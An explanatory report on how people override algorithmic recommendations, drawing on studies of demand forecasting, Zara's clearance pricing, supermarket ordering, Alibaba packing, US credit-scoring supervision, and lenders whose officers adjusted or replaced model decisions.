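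*The difficult step in effecting forecasting process change (1 of 2)* (2020), an account of the case by the software company SAS, reports that only 51.3% of the changes planners made to reflect market intelligence improved accuracy. For the smallest changes, the figure was under 45%.

The second company is Organon, a Dutch drug maker. Its head office used more careful statistics than the four British-based companies. Each month a program re-estimated a range of models on the latest sales, chose one based on recent accuracy, and sent the forecasts to managers in 35 countries. *What drives the quality of expert SKU-level sales forecasts* (Franses and Legerstee, 2011) reports that the local managers' forecasts still differed from the model's about 90% of the time.

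In a survey of 42 of these managers, 22 did not use the model's forecast as an input at all. Their figures count as overrides, but these managers were not correcting the model. They were more like Churchman's laboratory players, who departed from advice without considering it. A high override rate can therefore mislead as much as a low one when it is used to measure how much people review a model's recommendations.

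The local managers knew things the model did not. Franses and Legerstee (2007), in *What drives the relevance and quality of experts' adjustment to model-based forecasts?*, examined 171 combinations of country and product category. The managers' departures from the model helped predict sales to a statistically significant degree in 85 of them, and pointed the wrong way in only 12. Yet the managers' forecasts were less accurate than the model's on average, because the managers adjusted too much. Their typical departure was about as large as the model's forecast itself. Franses and Legerstee (2011), in *Experts' adjustment to model-based SKU-level forecasts*, found that giving the managers' changes less weight made the forecasts more accurate. The managers were probably not careless, because part of their bonuses depended on how well they forecast.

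The 2007 paper also reports that the departures were fairly predictable from earlier departures and errors, which would suggest that they came more from habit than from new information. But the regression had twelve explanatory terms and fewer than 20 months of data for each product, so much of the reported fit could be due to chance.

### Six studies together

Because two drug companies and a few other firms might be unusual, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed public data from six studies, about 147,000 forecasts, in the same way. Adjustment typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. Upward changes were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward changes, especially large ones, usually helped.

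Fahimnia and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the analysis, report improvement ranging from 16.5% in one dataset to 84.4% in another. The average of just over half is therefore a poor guide to what to expect from a particular company.

Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that planners made effective use of information the algorithm lacked, although such information is the usual argument for letting them override it. Planners seemed to respond to cues that were irrelevant or had little predictive value. This fits the British-based companies, where planners studied the latest movements in a sales graph closely and often ignored earlier years. It fits Organon less well, because the managers' changes to the forecasts there did contain useful information. Perhaps planners have some useful information, but the changes they make for other reasons obscure it. Correcting for the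 planners' usual bias improved the adjusted forecasts, as we would expect if their adjustments contained some useful information.

### Planners and AI forecasts

The systems described so far mostly projected past sales forward. Newer ones use machine learning and can take in prices, promotions and the weather, which removes some of the planner's advantage. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) analyses 30 million forecasts for 2019 from such a system at a large European grocery retailer, each for one product in one shop on one day. Planners changed roughly 5% of them, according to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from KLU, the university where two of the researchers worked.

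In a familiar pattern, large increases were common and often inaccurate, while large decreases were rarer and generally better. Only half of the changes improved the forecast, and on average they did not make it more accurate. Some planners adjusted for a discount or the weather when the AI system had already done so, counting the same effect twice. When planners had information that was unavailable to the system, such as a local event or a competitor's plans, the chance of improving the forecast rose to more than 70%.

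*Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) uses about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer to compare how its planners treated forecasts from a conventional model and from the AI system that was replacing it. Planners made larger adjustments to the AI forecasts. They reacted especially strongly when those forecasts were poor, which the researchers attribute to high expectations that the system had failed to meet. But they made smaller adjustments as the algorithm's performance improved, so they evidently noticed the improvement.

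It is less clear that the AI label itself caused the larger adjustments. McKinley, Brau and Aloysius also ran two laboratory experiments, in which the type of algorithm had no significant effect apart from its performance. At the retailer, other things may have changed along with the system, including how familiar planners were with its errors. In both settings, though, people reacted more strongly to poor forecasts when they came from AI.

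Fahse and Schmitt (2023), in *Exploring the Synergies in Human-AI Hybrids*, traced more than 1.4 million forecasting decisions over 69 months at a bakery business. Staff quickly began to rely on the AI system's forecasts, and errors fell. When they overrode the system, they made the forecasts worse on average.

Yet the bakery's sales also fell. The system aimed to reduce forecast error and thereby overproduction, so its forecasts drifted downward over time and the bakery made less to sell. An employee who ordered extra loaves would have appeared to add error on a measure such as forecast value added, but might have been protecting sales, much as the British-based retailer's forecasters were protecting their shops from empty shelves. The bakery's records show that a forecast can become more accurate while the business does worse, but not that the overrides were right. Measuring the effect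 of overrides on profit requires a different kind of study, such as a field experiment.

In a field experiment with about 1,888 retail products, Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023, *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*) found that planners improved AI forecasts most when the forecasts were long-range and uncertainty was low. They were least likely to help with short-range forecasts under high uncertainty.

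### Did better models bring override rates down?

In the mid-2000s, planners changed 75% of forecasts. By 2019, with AI, they changed 5%. One possible explanation is that the models improved and people interfered less. If so, human review might fade as AI improves further.

The early retailer does not fit this explanation. In 2004 and 2005, its forecasters changed only about 8% of forecasts in the larger product group and 14% in the smaller one, although the forecasting system used no AI. The system was not unusually accurate either. On the forecasts they left unchanged, its median error was 13.5%, slightly worse than the 12.7% they would have got by repeating the previous week's sales.

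Four people were responsible for more than 26,000 forecasts a week, or about 6,500 each, which allows about 22 seconds per forecast in a 40-hour week. At the drug company, three logistics managers prepared the initial forecasts for about 350 products a month, and fifteen product managers helped review them.

The retailer's forecasters overrode a smaller share of forecasts than the drug company's logistics managers, but each would have changed roughly thirty times as many. At a rate of 8%, each forecaster would have changed about 520 forecasts a week. The drug company's rate of 63% amounts to about 220 changes a month in total, or about 17 a week for each manager.

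It helps to split the override rate into two parts:

override rate = share of forecasts examined × share of examined forecasts changed

An override rate depends on the share of forecasts that planners examine and the share of those that they change. A better model should reduce the second share, because planners will find less to correct. A heavier workload reduces the first. Suppose the retailer's forecasters had changed 70% of the forecasts they examined, which is about the manufacturers' overall override rate. Their 8% override rate would then mean that they had examined only 11% of all forecasts. This is an illustration and not an estimate, because nobody recorded which forecasts they examined, but it shows that an override rate can fall sharply without any improvement in the model.

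A comparison between retailers is also fairer than one between a manufacturer and a retailer. Among retailers, the override rate fell modestly, from between 8% and 14% in the mid-2000s to about 5% in 2019, and AI may not account for all of the fall. The grocery retailer's system produced about 82,000 forecasts a day, so planners can't have given each one much thought. They changed around 4,000 a day, though many of these changes may have come from a single decision about a promotion. They paid more attention to expensive products, and how often they stepped in depended partly on a product's freshness and discounts, which is how people would behave if they had to ration their attention.

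Workload explains only part of the gap in override rates between manufacturers and retailers. The retailer's demand was steadier, so there was less to correct. Repeating the last period's sales gave a median error of about 13% on most of its products, compared with 22% to 26% at the manufacturers. The retailer also forecast every week, so it could correct mistakes early. Both are features of the business rather than the model, and both would lower the override rate.

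Model quality does matter within a single company. McKinley and colleagues found smaller adjustments as forecasts improved, and the bakery's staff soon relied on a system that made fewer errors. A change in workload is not the obvious explanation in either case. But McKinley and colleagues report how much planners changed the forecasts, not how often, and their planners adjusted more after the switch to AI. Organon's managers departed from a carefully chosen model nine times out of ten. A good model does not guarantee a low override rate when people have time to produce their own figures, and perhaps a bonus that encourages them to do so.

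The best test would vary the number of products per planner while keeping the model the same, then vary the model while keeping the number of products the same, but none of these studies did this. For now, the most reasonable reading is that the number of forecasts per person explains much of the gap between 75% and 5%, steadier retail demand explains some of it, and better models explain a smaller part. This is more worrying for human oversight than if better models were the main explanation. Planners who stop overriding because the forecasts are good can start again if the forecasts get worse, but planners with 22 seconds per forecast may not notice the change.

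## Company records of pricing and ordering decisions

Unlike a demand forecast, a price or stock order takes effect as soon as a manager confirms it. Several companies have recorded what a model recommended for such decisions and what their staff then did. Override rates in these records range from about 6% to more than 80%. Workload again helps explain the differences, but at Zara some managers overrode the model more often when they had more prices to set.

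### Zara's rule of thumb

Zara ends every season with a clearance sale of about 10 to 12 weeks. Until 2007, the manager responsible for each country chose the markdowns from a weekly report on stock and sales. The report included an estimate of how long the stock would last:

run-out time = stock remaining ÷ latest weekly sales

If the stock was going to outlast the sale, the manager usually cut the price. Managers also cut prices to merge two price categories. Under company rules, garments that had the same price during the season had to keep sharing a price, prices could only fall, and two categories that reached the same price could not separate again. Each merger therefore left the manager with fewer prices to set for the rest of the sale.

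A markdown that clears the stock can bring in less revenue than keeping the original price. Suppose 600 coats remain with eight weeks to go, and 50 sell each week at €40. The run-out time is 12 weeks, so a markdown is due under the rule. If a price of €25 would raise sales to 75 a week, the shop would sell every coat and take €15,000. At €40 it would sell only 400 coats but take €16,000.

Caro and Gallien (2011) worked with Zara's pricing team on a model that maximizes revenue, and tested it in a controlled field experiment in all Belgian and Irish stores in 2008. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca report a 5.8% gain in clearance revenue. Zara then introduced the system country by country. Because Zara paid managers in proportion to the revenue they generated, it expected them to follow the recommendations voluntarily.

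### What the managers did with the model

Many of them did not. These are the figures for the winter 2010 sale:

| Manager's decision | Zara's own stores (34 countries) | Franchises (22 countries) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the recommended price | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |

The median markdown the model recommended was zero, while the median managers chose was 19.9%. The averages were much closer, at 14.2% and 17.7%, so the medians exaggerate the disagreement. But they do reflect a common pattern in which the model recommended leaving a price unchanged that week and the manager cut it anyway.

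Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca used a two-step regression to find out when managers departed from the model. The first step estimates the chance that a manager changes the recommended price. The second estimates the size of the change, as a percentage of the recommended price, and corrects for the fact that the prices managers chose to change are not a random sample. Both steps allow for differences between countries, weeks and types of garment.

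| | Own stores | Franchises |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 39.0% | 53.6% |
| Average change, counting unchanged prices as zero | 11.6% | 17.2% |
| Effect of one more week of stock on the chance of an override | +0.9 points | +1.0 points |
| Effect of one more week of stock on the size of the change | +1.3 points | +0.9 points |
| Effect of one more price category on the chance of an override | +2.6 points | −1.5 points |
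| Effect of one more price category on the size of the change | +2.6 points | no clear effect |

Stock affected overrides as we would expect if managers were still using the old rule. They were about 9 percentage points more likely to override the price of a category whose stock would last ten weeks longer. When they overrode the model, they typically ended up with one fewer price category than it recommended. The system's screen may have encouraged this, because Zara had modelled it on the old reports and it still displayed run-out times prominently.

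The number of price categories, a measure of workload, had opposite effects on the managers of Zara's own stores and on franchise managers. A demand planner with thousands of forecasts saves work by accepting the model's figures, but a Zara manager could also save work by overriding the model, since merging two categories meant fewer decisions in later weeks. The managers of Zara's own stores seem to have done this more when they had more categories. Part of that result may arise simply because only a manager who still has several categories can merge any. Franchise managers were somewhat more likely to leave a complicated set of prices to the model, although the evidence for this is weak.

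Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that working alongside colleagues affected how often managers overrode the model. Zara set prices for its own stores at its Spanish headquarters, where managers might have felt they had to prove themselves when the work got harder. Franchise managers worked separately, so they may have found it easier to hand over control to the model. This explanation is a guess because the records don't include what managers thought of one another.

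### Two changes to the screen

Zara responded by changing what managers saw. In summer 2011 it added a revenue score:

revenue score = clearance revenue ÷ value of the starting stock at regular prices

The score ran from 0 to 100, and raising it was the same as raising revenue. Showing managers the score had no significant effect on adherence. A manager who saw a score of 45 could not easily tell whether that was good. In summer 2012, Zara also began showing managers their own score for the same type of garment from the same week of the previous year. Franchise adherence, which started at 46.4%, then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to adherence in Zara's own stores.

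Zara made each change everywhere at once, so there was no unaffected group. Managers of Zara's own stores served as the comparison, even though they saw the same new screens and had helped design them. If the changes also raised these managers' adherence, the true effect on franchises was larger than 9.5 points.

Managers also varied widely around the average. Adherence rose by 15.3 points among the quarter of franchise managers who had followed the model least, and fell by 4.7 points among the quarter who had followed it most. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca emphasize the first group's improvement. But some of this pattern is probably due to chance, because managers with unusually low or high adherence in one period tend to move back towards the average in the next.

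Zara's revenue scores also improved between 2010 and 2013. Even after both changes, average adherence was below 70%. IESE's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023), a summary from the business school where Sáez de Tejada Cuenca works, reports that revenue was lower for managers who departed from the model more often. This compares countries, which differ in many other ways. The 2008 experiment is stronger evidence that the model was good, but because it compared the new pricing process with the old one, it cannot show how much revenue a particular override lost, or whether some overrides gained revenue because a manager knew about a local holiday or a trend.

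### Costs the models left out

Supermarket managers sometimes corrected for something the model had missed, which Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca do not think Zara's managers were doing. Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2007), in *Ordering behavior in retail stores and implications for automated replenishment*, studied orders for 19,417 product-store combinations at five supermarkets in one chain. An automated system recommended the orders, and the managers consistently moved some of them forward from busy days to quieter ones.

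The system did not account for the cost of unpacking deliveries and filling shelves, which is harder to arrange on busy days, or for the extra sales a store can make by keeping its shelves better stocked. How much managers moved an order depended on factors such as the available shelf space and the size of a case compared with the product's usual sales. Van Donselaar and colleagues concluded that the managers were adding value.

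They then built a method that learned from the managers' decisions how to adjust the system's orders. In the version published in 2010, they credit the theory behind Bowman's production rules. The new method spread the handling work more evenly than the managers had, with similar stock levels. As in Bowman's theory, the managers were right to adjust the orders but did so inconsistently.

At Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, an algorithm told warehouse workers which box to use for each order and how to pack it to leave as little empty space as possible. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, found that workers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, usually by taking a larger box. Sun and colleagues divide these overrides into two types. In an information deviation, the worker has information the algorithm lacks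 and a better solution. In a complexity deviation, the worker is unable or unwilling to carry out the instructions exactly, for example because the items fit the box by the algorithm's calculation but are very awkward to pack.

Either way, switching boxes took time. Sun and colleagues therefore trained a new algorithm to predict which packages workers would want to move to a larger box and change the instructions for those packages in advance. They tested it over two weeks in 2018 with 757 workers and 782,360 packages, randomly assigning orders to the old algorithm or the new one. Among the packages the new algorithm targeted, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Washington University in St. Louis' *Zhang wins Olin Award for research on Alibaba packing time* (2020) reports that the method could save Alibaba more than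 $3 million a year.

A falling override rate can therefore have different causes. At Zara, managers' decisions moved closer to the model's objective, which had not changed, whereas Alibaba's algorithm was changed to recommend what workers were likely to choose. A packer who would have chosen the larger box anyway now counts as following the recommendation, but has given up no control over the decision.

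### Orders cut after empty shelves

Other overrides come from a misunderstanding. In *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, Özdemir and Tenhiälä studied packaged meat and ready meals at three stores of an upmarket European chain. In each store, one employee reviewed all the system's proposed orders for a product group. The system proposed 11,343 orders, and the employees changed 2,418 of them, or 21%. They cut 1,780 and raised 638.

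(The rate depends on what counts as a recommendation. On many other days the system proposed ordering nothing, which left nothing to cut. If those days are included, employees made cuts in 8.6% of decisions instead of 15.7%.)

Employees cut 20.7% of proposed orders when the product had sold out in the previous week, and 14.6% otherwise. Sales figures understate demand when a product sells out. If a store sells all 30 of its ready meals by midday but could have sold 50 by closing time, it records only 30 sales. A good ordering system estimates the missing sales and proposes a larger order, which looks excessive to an employee who takes 30 as the day's demand. Psychologists call the employee's mistake censorship bias, because the stockout has hidden, or censored, part of the demand.

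Özdemir and Tenhiälä estimate a 37% chance of a stockout when an employee cut an order after a recent stockout, compared with 15% for other cuts. Some of this difference arises because products that have just run out are more likely to run out again, even without an override. In their online supplement, they estimate that a recent stockout raises the risk of another by 6.5 percentage points when the employee accepts the proposal and by 22.2 points when the employee cuts it.

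The researchers then looked at 842 cuts in two other stores, 154 of which preceded a stockout, and simulated the effect of blocking some of them:

| Cuts blocked | Number blocked | Number that preceded a stockout | Change in profit | Change in cost of holding stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cuts | 549 | 111 | +0.60% | +4.10% |
| Large cuts | 293 | 43 | +1.34% | +3.58% |
| Cuts after a recent stockout | 128 | 51 | +1.05% | +1.02% |

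Profit on these products averaged 4.14 times the cost of holding them. Blocking small cuts would raise profit by 0.60%, or about 2.5% of holding costs, which is less than the 4.10% it would add to those costs. Blocking cuts made after a stockout was the best of the three policies. The benefits might be smaller in practice, because a customer who cannot find one ready meal may buy another.

Demand planners usually improved a forecast when they lowered it, but the direction of an override is evidently not a reliable guide to its quality. Knowing what the person probably misread is more useful. Even so, 77 of the 128 cuts made after a stockout did not lead to another stockout, and some of the employees who made them may have had good reasons. Özdemir and Tenhiälä suggest that a warning might be enough.

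### What separates high override rates from low ones

The highest override rate comes from a consumer electronics company that gave its experts a system for recommending stock levels. After a year, the experts were overriding it more than 80% of the time. Marshall Fisher, who had seen his own black-box models fail with managers, described the case with Ananth Raman in a 2010 book, which Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite. Fisher and Raman thought the company had concentrated on the technical side and paid too little attention to how its managers behaved.

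| Who made the decision | What they decided | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Experts at the electronics company | Stock levels | over 80% |
| Zara franchise managers, 2010 | Clearance prices | 54% |
| Zara own-store managers, 2010 | Clearance prices | 39% |
| Supermarket employees | Orders for chilled food | 21% |
| Alibaba warehouse workers | Boxes | 6% |

The most obvious difference between the top and the bottom of this table is established habit. Zara's managers already had their own method, as the electronics company's experts presumably did, while the supermarket employees had used their system for more than three years. Time alone does not seem to be enough, since the rate at the electronics company was still above 80% after a year. It is also uncertain whether habit was the cause, because the people with the strongest habits were also the most senior.

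Costs the model leaves out explain why some people override it, but not why override rates differ so much. These costs were clearly important at Alibaba, which had the lowest rate, and apparently unimportant at Zara, where rates were much higher. Overrides made for this reason are also easier to prevent, since the company can add the missing cost to the model.

Workload is harder to judge. The early retailer's forecasters, who changed about 8% of forecasts in its larger product group, probably had time to examine only a few of them. Alibaba's rate was slightly lower, at 6%, but workers there probably had no objection to most of the instructions, since someone packing a box can hardly avoid noticing whether the goods fit. At Zalando, an online fashion retailer where Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran pricing experiments, the intervention rate of about 7% could in principle reflect either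 too little time to examine the recommendations or agreement with most of them.

*The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, a field experiment on store ordering, found that managers followed the system most when demand was hard to forecast and the algorithm was least precise, which is when their own judgement would have been most valuable. They overrode it most when it was precise and they had least to add. The researchers call this a compliance trap, and suggest that people rely on the algorithm when a task is difficult and on themselves when it seems easy. If the same is true elsewhere, frequent overrides could still give a company little protection against the model's worst errors.

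Pay had less influence than Zara expected. Its managers earned more when revenue rose, which the model was designed to achieve, yet they overrode it 39% to 54% of the time. Perhaps they believed they would earn more by clearing the stock. The supermarket employees received a fixed salary and a bonus based on the whole store's annual profit, so a single order made almost no difference to their pay. None of these companies varied pay while keeping everything else the same, so the effect of pay remains largely unknown.

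Managers may also override less often when their colleagues can see them do it. At Zara, managers of company-owned stores worked near their colleagues and overrode less often than franchise managers. They were also required to use the system, while franchise managers could ignore it, and this difference may matter more. Zara deliberately left the final decision to its managers. A company that required managers to justify each override, as some landlords did with rent-setting software, would probably see fewer overrides, including fewer good ones.

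### What managers would have done without the model

Company records don't show what a manager would have decided without the model, but Zara's old rule gives a fair idea of it. When a category was selling fast enough to run out before the end of the sale, the old rule usually called for no markdown, and the model often recommended the same. A manager who relied entirely on the old rule would then appear to be following the model. Higher adherence for such products may therefore show only that the rule and the model agreed, and the overall figure of 61% probably overstates the model's influence.

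How people arrive at an override is equally unclear. The regression for Zara assumes that a manager first decides whether to change the price and then by how much. *Sales Force Behavior, Pricing Information, and Pricing Decisions* (2015) found that a similar sequence explained the prices set by salespeople at a grocery distributor, who did not blindly adopt the recommended changes. But when Özdemir and Tenhiälä tried a step-by-step model on their supermarket data, it predicted stockouts no better than their simpler one. A manager could also choose a price first and look at the recommendation afterwards.

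Managers might not look at a model's recommendation before setting a price. Zara's franchise managers were free to set markdowns without the system, so their 54% override rate could include many decisions made without considering the recommendation. Some of the 46% recorded as adherence could come from the same managers, in weeks when they left a price alone and the model also recommended no change.

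## Overrides in credit scoring

Banks have had less freedom than retailers to let staff override a model, because government examiners ask how often loan officers depart from a credit score, and why. In the United States, supervisors came to treat frequent disagreement with a model as a weakness in a bank's controls. Loan officers continued to disagree with models anyway. At one European bank, they changed the facts they entered into the model. A Chinese lender that had let an AI system make every decision later hired officers to make the decisions with the system's advice.

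### Scorecards and cutoffs

A credit score sums up how likely an applicant is to repay. Analysts build one from a sample of past accounts. According to the FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling*, a chapter of the manual that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation wrote for its bank examiners, the sample normally includes at least 1,000 accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly and about 750 rejected applicants, whose repayment the analysts have to guess. The analysts look for facts that distinguish good accounts from bad ones and give points for each. A small made-up scorecard might look like this:

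| Characteristic | Answer and points |
|---|---|
| Years in current job | under 2: 20; 2 to 5: 35; over 5: 50 |
| Housing | rents: 20; owns: 45 |
| Late payments in the past two years | none: 90; one: 50; two or more: 0 |
| Share of available credit in use | under 30%: 70; 30% to 70%: 45; over 70%: 15 |

An applicant gets 35 points for three years in the same job, 20 for renting, 90 for never having paid late and 45 for using half of the available credit, for a total score of 190.

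The lender then chooses a cutoff. Applicants who reach it get a recommendation to approve and the rest get a recommendation to decline. The right cutoff depends on what good and bad loans are worth:

break-even odds = loss on a bad loan ÷ profit on a good loan

If a good loan earns $300 and a bad one loses $6,000, the lender needs at least 20 good loans to cover the loss from each bad one. If people who scored 200 have repaid at odds of exactly 20 to 1, the cutoff should be 200, and an applicant who scored 190 falls just short.

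Scorecards date from the 1940s, but they became a business after William Fair and Earl Isaac founded a company in 1956 to build them for lenders. Credit cards helped them spread because card issuers received far more applications than their staff could review individually. Scoring became common in mortgage lending only in the mid-1990s, as Dan Immergluck, who studies access to credit, notes in the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003), a collection of statements by bankers, researchers and campaigners. By then banks were also scoring small businesses.

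### Low-side and high-side overrides

A low-side override is the approval of an applicant who scores below the cutoff. For example, a loan officer might approve the applicant with 190 points after learning of their large savings at the bank, which the scorecard ignores. A high-side override is the refusal of an applicant who scores above the cutoff, perhaps because the officer has just heard that the applicant's employer is closing.

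Both officers had private information. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024), whose text dates from March 2007, calls such decisions informational overrides. It distinguishes them from policy overrides, which follow a special rule that managers have set for certain applications, and intuitional overrides, which rest on judgement instead of the score.

Supervisors calculate a separate rate for each side of the cutoff:

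low-side override rate = approvals below the cutoff ÷ applicants below the cutoff

high-side override rate = refusals above the cutoff ÷ applicants above the cutoff

An override rate means little unless we know which group it is a percentage of. Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 700 score above the cutoff and 300 below. Officers refuse 35 of the 700, a high-side override rate of 5%, and approve 30 of the 300, a low-side rate of 10%. The override rate for all applicants is 6.5%. The 30 low-side overrides make up 4.3% of the 695 loans the bank approves.

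Some banks used a band of scores, for example 190 to 210, instead of a single cutoff, and sent every applicant inside it to an analyst. They left those decisions out of their override counts. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, thought this inappropriate. *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), the OCC's guidance for examiners, recommended counting overrides from the top of the band. If an officer approved an applicant who scored 190, the OCC would count an override that the bank would not.

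### What examiners looked for

The OCC issued that guidance after its examiners found banks misusing their scorecards. The problems it listed included excessive overrides, poorly trained staff, and scorecards applied to customers they were not built for. When it announced the guidance, the OCC (1997) warned that excessive overrides could undermine a model's integrity. The FDIC manual similarly states, "A high volume of overrides is equivalent to having no cut-off score". The OCC expected banks to set a maximum override rate, sort overrides by reason, track how the resulting loans performed, and phase out any type of override they could not show to be effective.

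The OCC gave no number for an acceptable override rate. It thought that a reasonable rate depended on the type of loan, on whether the score made the decision or only informed it, and on how recently the bank had switched to scoring. Bankers nevertheless heard that examiners had a limit of 10%. In reply to a reader's question, the newsletter Compliance Action (1999) said that this limit was "the word on the street" about OCC examiners but did not appear in the written examination procedures. It advised banks to audit their overrides at 5% or even less. The FDIC's chapters on underwriting and scoring contain no numerical limit either. The 10% rule was therefore informal at most, though the rumour alone may well have changed what banks did.

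Fair lending was one reason for the concern. US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and several other characteristics. If a bank follows the score alone, two applicants with the same score get the same answer. Overrides let an officer treat them differently, perhaps without noticing. An officer might ask one applicant with 190 points about savings and approve the loan, then refuse another with 190 points without asking. OCC examiners looked for such unequal treatment by comparing people approved through overrides with refused applicants from protected groups with similar scores. Immergluck cites the Deposit Guaranty case, in which a lender had favoured non-minority applicants in its overrides. He also warns that a lender could leave such decisions to outside mortgage brokers and so report few or no overrides.

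Overrides also make it harder to tell whether the scorecard works. Suppose 10% of all applicants below the cutoff would default, compared with 6% of those just above it. Officers approve only the low scorers with large savings, and 4% of these default. In the bank's records, people below the cutoff then seem safer than people just above it. A bank that believed this might lower the cutoff and lend to the rest of the low scorers, who are much riskier.

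FICO's *Model Management Best Practices* offers a rule of thumb that loans made through low-side overrides should perform no worse than loans just above the cutoff. The officers in the same example pass easily, since 4% of their override loans default, against 6% of loans just above the cutoff. Compliance Action suggested a harsher check, whether overridden loans made up a disproportionate share of bad loans. If 3% of all the bank's loans default, the officers fail this test, because their 4% is above average. But low-side overrides concern applicants who look risky, so even a very good officer may have a higher default rate than the bank as a whole. Neither check works for high-side overrides, since a refused applicant has no loan to repay.

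Supervisors did not want officers to accept every score, and they allowed for more overrides while a bank was getting used to a new system. The OCC told banks to watch override levels for signs that a model had missed something important. In the United Arab Emirates, the central bank's *Input and Output Overrides* requires a bank to recalibrate or replace a model that its staff override often and materially.

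The FDIC manual lists a very low number of exceptions (approved loans that break the bank's lending policy) as a warning sign. The reason given is that the policy may be too vague to break, not that officers may have stopped reading applications. The American documents give examiners several ways to test officers who disagree with a score, but very few ways to test officers who always agree. An officer who has to justify every override, but never an acceptance, has a reason to accept the score when in doubt.

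### The guidance in force in late 2026

Much of this is no longer official policy. On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve issued new joint guidance on the risks of using models. The OCC's bulletin on it, *Model Risk Management* (2026), rescinds the 1997 scoring guidance and the broader guidance on models that the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued in 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaces that agency's copy of the 2011 guidance, and the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) withdraws the FDIC's copy. The FDIC's credit card manual is not on the agencies' lists of withdrawn documents.

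The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It covers scorecards and conventional machine learning but not generative AI or AI agents, on which the agencies plan to ask for comments.

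In their guidance, the agencies recommend comparing a model's predictions with what later happened, and "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to get a model changed. This kind of human oversight applies to the model as a whole, and the guidance does not use the word "override". The experts might discover that the scorecard underrates people with savings, but they will not usually catch the mistake about the applicant with 190 points.

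### Changing the inputs

A bank can forbid overrides rather than just discourage them. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studies a large European bank that did this for consumer loans. Loan officers entered the applicant's details, and the system returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24. Until the end of 2008 the bank lent only to applicants rated 14 or better, and from January 2009 only to those rated 11 or better. Officers could not overrule a rejection, but they could change the details and ask for a new rating.

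The officers had good reason to try. They could earn a bonus of up to 25% of salary that depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether borrowers repaid. The bank ranked them against one another at least weekly. When it tightened the cutoff, it left their targets unchanged.

Between May 2008 and June 2010, officers requested 442,255 ratings for 242,011 applications, an average of 1.83 each. In one case from May 2009, a customer wanted to borrow €4,000. The officer entered a monthly income of €1,900 and debts of €23,000, and the system returned a rating of 12, one step short of approval. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, which produced an 11. The officer then turned the loan down and corrected the debts to €19,000, and the system rejected the application again. Finally, the officer changed the debts back to €10,000 and made the loan.

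Some repeated attempts must have been honest corrections. But the number of attempts jumped at the cutoff, and when the bank moved the cutoff, the jump moved with it. Loans that had taken more attempts also defaulted more often. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of attempts was associated with a 10% to 15% higher default rate. Default rates were higher still when the officer had made the changes quickly.

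The extra attempts predicted more defaults, which they should not have done if officers had been using private information to help good customers whom the model underrated. Bonuses probably influenced most of the harmful changes more than judgement did. The published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), estimates that the bank's incentives reduced its return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

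This bank's low-side override rate was zero. Its official systems kept only the last rating for each application, so the final decision always matched the recommendation. Berg and colleagues could count the earlier attempts only because one little-used risk system had stored them, which most officers did not know. The drug-company planners who adjusted their forecasting software until the forecast looked right worked around the model in much the same way. The rule in the United Arab Emirates addresses this problem directly by requiring banks to document and approve changes to a model's inputs as well as its outputs.

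### A lender that went back to loan officers

The clearest case of a firm giving an automated decision back to people comes from a licensed small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, described in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). Loan officers made the lending decisions from 2016 to 2020. From 2021 to mid-2023, an AI system made all of them without human involvement. Since then, the AI system has made recommendations and newly hired officers have decided.

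The company brought people back because its AI system was refusing so many applicants that the company could not grow, not because it was worried about oversight. The system had begun refusing so many after Chinese regulators capped interest rates, because it could no longer make up for a risky borrower by charging more.

Under the new arrangement, the AI system analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. It suggests terms even when it recommends refusal. An officer then meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who handled the application, and makes the final decision.

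Chen and colleagues analysed about 18,500 of the loans that officers approved in 2024. The AI system had recommended refusing 60.9% of them. Officers also made the terms more generous:

| Average for approved loans | AI recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Amount (yuan) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term (months) | 16.6 | 24.6 |

The AI system had recommended refusing 61% of the approved loans in the sample. This is not the share of the system's refusals that officers overrode. Chen and colleagues had no data on the applications that officers turned down, so neither the low-side nor the high-side override rate is known. About 11,300 of the loans were low-side overrides. If the system had recommended refusing 20,000 applications in all, the low-side override rate would be 56%. If it had recommended refusing 200,000, the rate would be under 6%.

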